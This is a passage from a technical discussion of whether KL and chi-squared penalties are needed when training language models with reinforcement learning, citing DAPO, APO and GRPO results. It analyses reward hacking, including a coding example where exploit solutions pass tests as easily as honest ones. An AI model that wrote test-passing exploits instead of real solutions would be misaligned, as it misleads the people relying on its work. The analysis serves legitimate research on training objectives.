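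Even where teams keep the penalty, it can be very weak. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 when training on school maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. If a penalty on divergence from the starting model had that weight, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty could restrain the model only if training stopped far from the optimum. The same paper reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty in a separate test with sparse rewards, but that penalty measured divergence from the policy that generated the data, so it worked as a trust region.

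*DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to change a great deal, whereas RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original. DAPO also replaces the learned reward model, which it regards as prone to hacking, with a rule that checks the final answer.

The theorems partly support this decision. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty strength proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so an almost perfect checker needs almost no penalty. A 0-or-1 reward also avoids the heavy-tail problem.

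Theorists could reply that a checker is still a proxy. In the coding example, honest solutions and exploits both pass the tests. With any KL penalty, however small, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio of four honest solutions to each exploit. Without a penalty, a policy that writes only exploits is also optimal, though training might still favour honest solutions for reasons other than the objective.

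They could also point to abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *APO* (2025) trained vision-language models with and without the penalty. The version without it did better on a visual maths benchmark at most training steps, but it did worse on general benchmarks and its training was less stable.

Practitioners have a good reason to hesitate to penalize $\chi^2$ in particular, because reasoning training is supposed to make rare answers common. Raising the probability of a correct solution from 1% to 90% produces a KL divergence of 3.8 nats and a $\chi^2$ of 80. If the solution starts at 0.01%, KL roughly doubles to 8 nats, while $\chi^2$ rises a hundredfold to about 8,100. The penalty would be the same for an exploit that started at the same probability and became equally common.
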